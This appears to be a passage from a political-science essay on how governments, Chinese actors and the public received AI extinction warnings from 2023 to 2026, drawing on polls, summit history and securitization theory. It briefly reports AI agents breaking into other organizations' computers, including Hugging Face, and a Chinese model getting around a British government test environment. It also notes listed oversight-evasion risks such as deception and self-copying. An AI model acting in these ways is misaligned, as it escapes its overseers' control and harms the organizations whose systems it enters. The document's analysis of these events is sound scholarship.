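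The concern among Chinese scientists predated the open letters, as did their contact with Americans. Tsinghua CISS (2026) says it has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. One participant says in Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* that many experts on both sides share similar concerns. But people who choose to attend such talks are more likely than most to agree, and the signatures of a few eminent professors are not evidence of what ordinary Chinese researchers thought. In 2024, Gao himself described human-level AI as a distant possibility.

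### Companies that said little

Much less is known about the companies. Alibaba and Tencent sent representatives to Bletchley, but no head of a leading Chinese AI company issued a warning in 2023 that drew attention comparable to Altman's. Chinese executives are less free than American ones to lead a public debate, and less inclined to, so their silence could mean either that they were unconcerned or that they were being careful.

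The first clear commitments came in 2024. In March, Peng Zhang, chief executive of the start-up Zhipu, signed a statement on red lines with Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing. In May, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit in Seoul. Sheehan found that Chinese universities were publishing a good deal of frontier safety research but the leading companies relatively little. This suggests that the companies were doing little safety work, although they may have done more than they published.

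By 2026 the executives were talking more, mostly about their ambitions. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies have begun to believe in human-level AI but not in superintelligence. If he is right, these companies may be building the process Gao warned about in 2021 without expecting the outcome Gao feared.

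| Question | Government in 2023 | Scientists who spoke out | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it accept that the threat is existential? | Not publicly, though it spoke of risks beyond human control | Yes | Unknown in 2023 |
| Does it give the threat priority? | No, development came first | Yes, they asked for a third of companies' AI research budgets | Little sign of it |
| Does it back an exceptional measure? | No, it wanted the ability to pause, on unstated terms | Partly, through red lines and shutdowns | No, Zhipu made voluntary promises in 2024 |
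| Can it authorize one? | Yes, within China | No | Only for its own models |

### Agreement, diplomacy or an older agenda

A domestic agenda that happened to use words similar to the scientists' best explains Beijing's official language in 2023, though that language could also have expressed real agreement with them or a bid for diplomatic influence. In September 2021, Lan Xue's committee wrote that people should "ensure that AI is always under human control", which Xi's Initiative repeated almost word for word two years later. The Chinese government's *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* offered to work with other countries on AI security in February 2023, a month before the pause letter.

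Chinese leaders had also long wanted AI to be "controllable", by which they seem to have meant that the state should control it. Their regulations at the time dealt mainly with online content, and in the policy texts that Guo and Zhang studied, the Chinese word for safety appears close to "stability". Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe a policy that has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong the leaders thought China was. This older agenda did not depend on a warning from Hinton. But scientists had helped write it, and some of them already worried about machines escaping control, so its language may have partly reflected that worry from the start.

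Chinese officials chose where to use those words for diplomatic reasons. Xi launched the Initiative before an audience of foreign leaders, and within a week China's Permanent Mission to the UN had sent it to Guterres in its *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). Beijing wanted developing countries to have more say over AI, and presented itself as their advocate. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* reports that China went further in 2026 and founded a World AI Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries.

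Real agreement would show most clearly in documents written for Chinese readers, and these did change after 2023. In July 2024 the Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety, in a list that also covered food, drugs and biosecurity, so they were evidently thinking of large accidents as well as forbidden text. That September, a framework issued under the guidance of China's internet regulator warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that an expert commentary on the regulator's website later described this as a risk to human survival. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the regulator and other agencies asked developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour.

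However, The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers and the public were highly optimistic about AI. On 13 September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, a concern about a rival's tools rather than AI acting on its own.

The strongest sign of agreement appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance"), 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk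 to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?"), an extract published eleven days later, repeated the passage, which suggests the wording was deliberate.

The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, and it may be the journal's own opinion. Still, the author introduces it as more alarming than deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. The author also repeats Zhang's complaints of 2023, accusing certain countries of repeatedly imposing export controls, meeting in small clubs and treating too much of AI as a security matter. A Party author could thus describe AI as a possible threat to human survival and, a few paragraphs later, object to Washington's securitization of it, in which the referent object is American national security.

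Chinese commentators also used the scientists' warning. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Should Take the Blame for AI's Possible Loss of Control?"; 钟言, 2026) cited Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI would escape control completely. It blamed the incident on America's market-led approach and its neglect of safety. This argument suited Beijing only until August, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government testing environment.

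The *Qiushi* essay's remedies are far milder than its warning. 青原 asked for monitoring, early warnings, emergency response and firm "red lines", but also wanted industry to have room to experiment and did not call for a slowdown. Because governments distrust one another, 青原 wanted them to cooperate first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate forecasting, public health and disaster relief. This is a sensible way to build trust over many years, but a strange plan for anyone who believes that the models are already slipping out of control.

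On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, President Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting added little detail.

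## The public and the critics

Ordinary citizens cannot order a company to stop training a model, so in Balzacq's terms they can give only moral support. But pollsters can ask them directly whether they accept a threat, which was not possible with Xi Jinping or the ambassadors on the Security Council. The answers are easy to misread. In 2023 the share of Americans who seemed to accept the warning ranged from about 60% to under 1%, depending on the question.

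### Agreement and concern in 2023

On 3 April, less than two weeks after the date on the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The previous question quoted the letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have made respondents more concerned.

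YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. This time YouGov left questions about the pause until later, let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible (10% did) and listed AI among nine possible causes. Again, 46% were concerned about AI, which ranked fifth behind nuclear weapons (66%), world war (66%), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

In the second poll, only 43% were concerned about the human race ending at all, slightly fewer than were concerned about AI ending it. Anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear the human race ending, so some people probably started to worry only when the pollster suggested a cause.

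Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 4,415 adults between 9 and 15 May. According to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023), 61% believed that AI could threaten civilization. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future* adds that 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. In both headlines, journalists treated a threat to civilization as a threat to humanity, although people could survive the collapse of a civilization.

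On 2 and 3 June, days after the extinction statement was published, the think tank Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 adults. After adjusting the results to match the US population, it estimated that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, half gave 15% or less, and the most common answer was about 1%. These results are compatible, because someone can think a disaster unlikely and still want governments to work on preventing it.

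Pew Research Center (2026) reports whether the increased use of AI "in daily life" makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. People often cite this trend, but it has little to do with extinction. The warnings also coincided with ChatGPT's first full year, and the poll cannot separate their effects.

### From agreement to priority

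An earlier Rethink Priorities poll, of 2,444 adults in April 2023, found less concern when it asked more demanding questions. Of the respondents, 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, and 9% thought so within ten. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, against 42% for nuclear war. In their daily lives, 72% worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all.

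The hardest test of public concern about AI is a question that does not mention it. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* tracks answers to the open-ended question "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), AI Impacts' review of about 28 surveys from that year, cites Gallup for its estimate that under 1% named AI.

| What Americans told pollsters in 2023 | Share | Pollster |
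|---|---|---|
| AI could threaten civilization | 61% | Reuters/Ipsos, May |
| They agree with the extinction statement | 59% | Rethink Priorities, June |
| They are concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov, April |
| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% | Rethink Priorities, April |
| AI is the likeliest cause of extinction | 4% | Rethink Priorities, April |
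| AI is the country's most important problem | Under 1% | Gallup, cited by AI Impacts |

The gap between seeing AI as a threat and treating it as a priority was clearest among young adults. In YouGov's second poll, 60% of those under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. Yet Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement with the extinction statement among people aged 18 to 24. Of those who disagreed, 36% said that other things mattered more, especially climate change. This was the most common reason, and younger people gave it particularly often. A smaller group, 23%, rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Much of the public opposition to the statement therefore came from people who objected to making the risk a priority without disputing that AI could cause extinction.

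### Support for a pause

The pause was popular despite this lack of urgency. In its first April poll, YouGov described the open letter, asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and found 69% in favour and 13% against. Rethink Priorities, whose question mentioned technology leaders on both sides, found 51% in favour and 25% against.

Many of these supporters did not expect extinction. In Rethink Priorities' population, 51% backed a pause and only 22% thought extinction within 50 years at least moderately likely, so at least 29% must have backed the pause while thinking extinction less likely than that. Some may have thought even a slight chance was reason enough, and others may have been worried about jobs or fake videos. Backing a pause is therefore poor evidence that someone accepted the threat.

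Most pollsters who asked about an AI pause did not say who would impose it. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, asked about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", and AI Impacts reports the result as 49% in favour and 25% against. A legally enforced pause is close to an exceptional measure, and no government audience went as far in 2023. But Rethink Priorities warned that such questions may collect "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot about a subject they have hardly considered. Voters who support a pause in a poll but never think about it again put no pressure on senators.

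### Did concern fade?

Public concern about AI ending the human race fell for a while after April 2023. MarketingProfs reports that 36% of the 1,110 adults YouGov surveyed in late 2024 were concerned about it, ten points fewer than in April 2023. YouGov (2025) found that the share rose again after March 2025, to 43%. Surveys by Gallup (2026) and Bentley University showed a similar pattern in the belief that AI does more harm than good, but Pew's measure of general concern hardly changed.

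| Question | 2023 | Lowest figure in 2024–25 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% | 36% | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

The split in the last row is new. In May 2023, about 70% of Donald Trump's voters thought AI could threaten humanity, compared with about 60% of Joe Biden's. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals had risen from 42% to 61% by September 2026, while concern among conservatives had barely changed. Trump was by then president and opposed to slowing AI down, so people may have been following their party, in which case the warning is becoming partisan.

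Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans still think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, 64% held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

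Coxon's and Hinton's warnings that month may not explain the result, since Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for a similar question in February, seven months earlier. About as many people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to put workers first as wanted it to keep AI under control. People can rate every item on a list "very important" because they don't have to choose between them.

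Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". YouGov had asked about the stronger claim that AI "will" end the human race, so the two polls cannot show a rise from 46% to 73%. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. Independent safety standards, which are ordinary regulation, had 86% support. Kamala Harris's version of the threat, people using AI to harm humanity, worried 52% of respondents more, while 33% were more worried about Geoffrey Hinton's version, autonomous AI agents.

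AI has also ranked near the bottom when people name problems unprompted. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults in July, and under 1% named the advancement of computers or technology as the country's main problem, while 28% named the government or poor leadership. By autumn the technology figure was 1%. Gallup has no separate category for AI and may count fear of losing a job to AI under unemployment, but that could hardly explain so large a gap. The pattern also appears outside the United States. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including Britain, France, Germany and Poland, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

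### What the critics rejected

In 2023, some of the audience rejected the warning publicly and at length. Newspapers tended to group these critics as sceptics, but they rejected different things.

The pause letter's first footnote cited the 2021 paper "Stochastic Parrots", which describes language models as systems that stitch together likely sequences of words without understanding them. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They were concerned about exploited workers, data taken without consent, a flood of synthetic text and images, and power concentrated in a few companies. They wanted urgent regulation but rejected the threat the letter described. In their view,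 the harms come from what people and companies do, and the letter's "powerful digital minds" were imaginary.

On 30 October, more than 100 civil society organizations and individuals, among them the Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, wrote to Rishi Sunak calling the Bletchley summit a missed opportunity. They complained that it was a closed event, preoccupied with remote existential risks, which shut out the workers and communities AI affected most. Their examples of AI's effects were losing a job because of an algorithm and being refused a loan because of a postcode. Their objections to the priority Sunak gave extinction, and to his choice of whom to consult, did not depend on extinction being impossible.

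Scholars have made a similar complaint on behalf of poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a 2024 article, accuses wealthy parties in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It argues against dismissing existential risk entirely, but questions whether it should rank first.

The investor Marc Andreessen rejected nearly everything in the warnings. In a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", he called it a category error to think that AI might decide to kill people, since it is not alive and wants nothing. This does not answer Hinton's argument about subgoals, which does not depend on a system being alive. Andreessen's firm had also invested in AI companies, which weakens his credibility about as much as the executives' interests weakened theirs. In October he went further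 and presented delay as the deadly threat, writing that slowing AI would lead to deaths that it could have prevented.

Open-source advocates mostly criticized the proposed remedy. On 31 October, the day before the summit, Mozilla published a joint statement on openness. The signatories, including Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, accepted that people could misuse openly available models, but said the same was true of closed ones. They called it naive or dangerous to believe that only tight, proprietary control could protect society. LeCun and Ng also thought the fear of extinction was exaggerated, but others could sign without sharing that view. Someone who believed in the danger might prefer open models, because more outsiders can check them for faults.

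### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Several of these critics shared an argument that was older than the open letters. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in 2022, already feared that stories about superintelligence drew attention from pressing problems. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its verdict that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The full argument needs four premises:

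1. Attention and money for the dangers of AI are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes a share that would otherwise go to present harms.
3. Legislators, regulators and funders therefore do less about those harms.
4. Whatever they do about extinction instead is not worth the loss.

A minister's time and a summit's agenda are limited. It is less clear that public attention is, since a frightening story can interest people in AI who had ignored it before. Current harms and existential risks can also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing systems can make other existential risks worse. For instance, officials who cannot tell real footage from fake might be more likely to blunder into a war. In such cases, work to reduce the current harm also helps reduce the existential risk.

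Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends mostly on how likely extinction is. A critic who puts the chance near zero will object to even a slight distraction, while someone who puts it at 10% will tolerate a large one. Studies of attention can test whether the distraction happens, but they can't settle how likely extinction is.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants to test whether such narratives distract the public from AI's immediate harms. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none.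 To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines raised belief in AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms also rose on the same scale, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the increase in the third experiment was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms. Perhaps bad news about AI makes people think worse of it in general.

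The one contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the same measure rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. A calculation from that experiment's published p-value suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely, so reading about extinction may still distract people from immediate harms, but probably not by much. Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

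### Public concern and government agendas

A survey experiment leaves out the scarcity that the distraction argument starts from. Participants can rate both bias and extinction at nine out of ten without giving anything up, whereas a minister with one summit, one bill and a fixed budget has to choose. Participants also saw the headlines only once and answered immediately, after a year in which most of them had probably already heard the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi's result is therefore evidence against distraction among voters but provides very little evidence about governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction. It calls the question contested and contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's finding with the argument of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can hide documented harms.

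Studies of attention itself are less conclusive. Hoes and Gilardi cite research finding that alarming British headlines about AI often followed existential themes, but counting those headlines does not show what editors would have printed instead. In December 2023, Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, examined new policies, online searches and fundraising and concluded that attention to existential risk had probably not distracted from current harms. His work has the same limitation, since nobody can observe how 2023 would have gone without the warnings.

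Government records give mixed support to the critics' claim that the extinction warnings drew attention and money away from present harms. The evidence from Washington mostly counts against it. Biden's executive order dealt at length with discrimination, workers and privacy, and Senate leaders devoted one of their nine forums to doomsday. At the UN Security Council, most members talked about disinformation after hearing about extinction. Britain is the critics' best case. Sunak's government gave its frontier taskforce £100 million in 2023, and in February 2024 it offered £10 million to help existing regulators, who deal with most present harms, prepare for AI. The difference fits the claim that the warnings moved money, but it does not show that the regulators would otherwise have received the £100 million. Without the warnings, Britain would most likely have held no summit at Bletchley,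 rather than one about present harms.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Hoes and Gilardi varied the message but not who delivered it, so their experiments cannot show whether people believe Hinton more readily than Altman. YouGov's second poll of April 2023 came a little closer to testing this by randomly assigning people different versions of a question about a pause. Support was 57% when the question didn't mention the letter, 61% when it mentioned "more than 1,000 technology leaders" and their fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. Only about 330 people saw each version, so a gap of less than roughly eight points could be chance. The longer versions also introduced the fears and the signatories together, so the poll cannot separate their effects. At most, it suggests that mentioning the signatories changed few minds among people already inclined to support a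 pause.

A cleaner experiment would give three groups the same warning, attributed to a scientist in one group, a company head in another and a prime minister in the third. Company heads would start at a disadvantage in the United States, where 74% of people told a Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026 that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These leaders may still persuade people if they argue against their own interest, as the criminal did in the 1966 experiment.

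## How long the acceptance lasted

No government or legislature that heard the warnings of 2023 backed an exceptional measure, so in the strict sense nobody had securitized AI and there was nothing to desecuritize. But many governments had accepted that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and that somebody should test for the danger. The claim that acceptance was short-lived has to be about this more limited kind.

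The claim that acceptance faded would be supported if governments withdrew measures, officials changed their language, the public worried less, or institutions closed. These can happen separately. For example, a minister can drop the word "safety" from a speech while civil servants go on running the same tests. Public concern about extinction dipped by late 2024 but then recovered, so it supports the claim only briefly.

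### From Seoul to Sacramento

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, and the participants went further than they had at Bletchley Park. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies chose their own levels and nobody could enforce the promise, but at Bletchley they had not agreed to withhold anything. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also signed a statement naming ways a model might evade human oversight, such as deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China attended the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

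In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and it would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Although bans on releasing dangerous products are ordinary regulation, as with medicines, this one went well beyond Biden's reporting duty.

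Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to singling out the largest and most expensive models, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold was probably not his main objection. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not forbid any release. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control.

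Newsom accepted the threat in both years but vetoed the stronger remedy in the first. The veto shows how little a sympathetic governor was willing to impose on his state's largest industry, and it is poor evidence that acceptance was fading.

### Washington and Paris in early 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised the previous July. The order's reporting duty had lasted just under fifteen months. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to require regular reports but never finished it. On 23 January, Trump signed an order that made American "dominance" in AI the goal of federal policy. The revocation is the clearest case of a withdrawn measure, and it removed the only legal obligation that Washington had created in response to the danger.

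Official language changed just as sharply at the third summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, the organizers had "not so much deprioritised as excised" discussion of risk. The Seoul signatories had promised to bring company safety frameworks to this meeting, but the frameworks came up at events in nearby hotels. Participants discussed Bengio's new international safety report in a back room. An opening speaker told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

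In Paris, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, who had repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament seventeen months earlier, announced a €200 billion fund. According to RUSI, discussion of current harms was muted, as was talk of extinction. This counts against the argument that talk of extinction had been crowding out discussion of current harms, because that discussion did not grow when talk of extinction faded.

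The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration, but they gave different reasons. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Vance worried too much regulation would hold the industry back, while Britain complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and left out national security. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports that China, France and India were among the signatories.

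The declaration offered little to anyone who believed the 2023 warnings. Knott notes in *Paris AI Summit summary* that it said nothing concrete about AI risks and did not mention the safety report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. He therefore places the British government among the critics who favoured regulation, alongside Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. That may be generous to Britain, which had an obvious interest in staying close to a new American administration. But because the declaration ignored the danger, neither Britain's refusal to sign nor China's signature is evidence of how concerned either government was about it.

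### New names for the same work

Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute in June 2025 and criticized the use of national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

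| Name in 2023–24 | Later name | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (Britain) | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control |
| AI Safety Institute (United States) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 | Voluntary testing with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, December 2025 | Shared work on testing methods |
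| AI Safety Summit | AI Action Summit, 2025; AI Impact Summit, 2026 | International meetings |

Britain's move from "safety" to "security" is hard to describe as desecuritization. It narrowed the referent object from people in general towards the state and its defences. The change mainly hurt critics concerned about discrimination, who had already felt shut out of the Bletchley summit, while research on loss of control continued.

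The testing agreements also lasted. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. In September 2025, eight months into Trump's term, both companies described continuing work with the American and British institutes. Canada's institute even kept its old name, the Canadian AI Safety Institute. In October 2026, it and its British counterpart recommitted to cooperation and planned to explore exchanging staff and coordinating tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

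None of this appeared in the speeches at the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, recalled approvingly that Vance had sought to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among Kratsios's themes. The final declaration stressed voluntary, industry-led measures and policies that enable innovation. MeriTalk, an American publication on government technology, contrasts this with the heavy emphasis on safety at Bletchley.

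The record up to that point supports a limited version of the claim. The US government had withdrawn its one binding measure, and summit language had changed almost completely within fifteen months of Bletchley. But the institutions were still open, and California had passed the first American statute on catastrophic risk from frontier AI during the supposed low point.

### Why the language changed

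The change of government explains the revocation well, since Trump's party had promised it and he did it on his first day. Changes of government explain much less elsewhere. Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 five weeks before the election. In Britain, Labour took office in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. More than two years later, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), ministers still wanted an international agreement before any dedicated AI law, a position close to Sunak's.

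France is the best test because Macron was president throughout, so a change of president cannot explain why its approach changed. In February 2025 he hosted the summit that pushed discussion of safety out to hotels. In November 2026 he gathered heads of government and company leaders to discuss what he called "real risks to our collective security". A visible danger can explain the difference. By early 2025 the public had used ChatGPT for more than two years without a disaster, which made the warnings increasingly easy to ignore. Then, in the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other organizations' computers.

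Still, visible incidents do not guarantee acceptance. Trump dismissed the fear of AI destroying humanity after those break-ins, even though he knew far more by then than any politician had in 2023. A politician can take hacking by AI agents seriously without accepting that such agents might cause extinction.

The investment announcements in Paris and the campaign against SB 1047 leave little doubt that commercial interest shaped what governments would consider. But companies also wanted light rules in 2023, when Sunak's white paper promised not to burden them, so commercial interest cannot easily explain why the language changed when it did. The money at stake had grown by 2025, which helps the explanation somewhat, but the warnings had returned by the autumn of 2026, when much more money was at stake and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of over $2 trillion.

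Another account is that the concern moved from speeches into routine administration more than it faded. The surviving institutes and SB 53 fit this account. The EU went furthest. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the accompanying code of practice names loss of control as one of them. This duty took effect six months after the Paris summit had treated the subject as an embarrassment. The Copenhagen School would generally welcome this outcome, but neither the British nor the American institute had the power to stop a model's release.

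### Rivalry and Sears's argument

Before most of the warnings of 2023, the political scientist Nathan Sears had explained why this might happen. *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to him, records that he finished his doctorate early that year. It also describes how he defined the great powers, unusually, as the states with the material capacity to destroy humanity, which he identified as the United States, Russia and China.

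Sears argued in his dissertation that attempts to securitize threats to humanity depend on the great powers. People who describe a technology as a danger to everyone compete with people who describe it as a matter of national security, and the two descriptions call for opposite conduct. Sears's earlier article *Existential security* (2020) took humankind as the referent object and listed mutual restraint among the means of protecting it. When the concern is national security, the usual recommendation is to get ahead of a rival. If that description wins inside the great powers, each of them races, and they fail to act together on a threat they all face.

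American policy after 2023 matches this closely. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the July 2025 plan treated winning the AI race as a national security imperative. A president who believes that has reason to resist any limit that might also slow American companies. In November 2026 the United States declined to sign Macron's declaration on AI safety but led another on keeping sensitive technology out of the wrong hands. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists ten signatories, which include Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates but not China.

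Rivalry explains the timing less well. Washington imposed its first major chip controls on China in October 2022 and tightened them two weeks before the Bletchley summit, yet China attended and signed the declaration. Rivalry was therefore already strong when the warnings had their greatest diplomatic success. It can explain why governments never agreed on a joint limit, but the change of president is also needed to explain why American officials stopped talking about safety in 2025.

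An objection to Sears is that national security and the survival of humanity do not always compete. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, accepts the distinction for nuclear weapons but says that the two are often intertwined, because a state cannot survive the collapse of civilization. Rival governments have sometimes acted on this. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963 and signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972.

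The objection refutes the strong claim that a national security narrative always defeats common action. But much of Sears's argument still holds. The Soviet Union went on to run a huge secret biological weapons programme, partly because its leaders suspected the Americans of cheating. A treaty between rivals needs verification, and verifying what happens inside a data centre is at least as hard as inspecting a laboratory.

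### The warnings return

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave the model to selected organizations so they could secure their software. In June the research group Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploiting software flaws was real and about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

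Anthropic controlled the model and had no audience to persuade, which fits Rita Floyd's view. The restriction was also brief. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

The US government responded by seeking access for itself. Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists its purposes as including stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership. Under a framework supporting the order, companies could voluntarily submit frontier systems for federal review. The government kept the framework confidential, and in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it. Secrecy is usually listed among exceptional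 measures, so the review was slightly closer to an exceptional measure than Biden's published order had been. But companies could decline to take part in the review, which they could not do under Biden's order.

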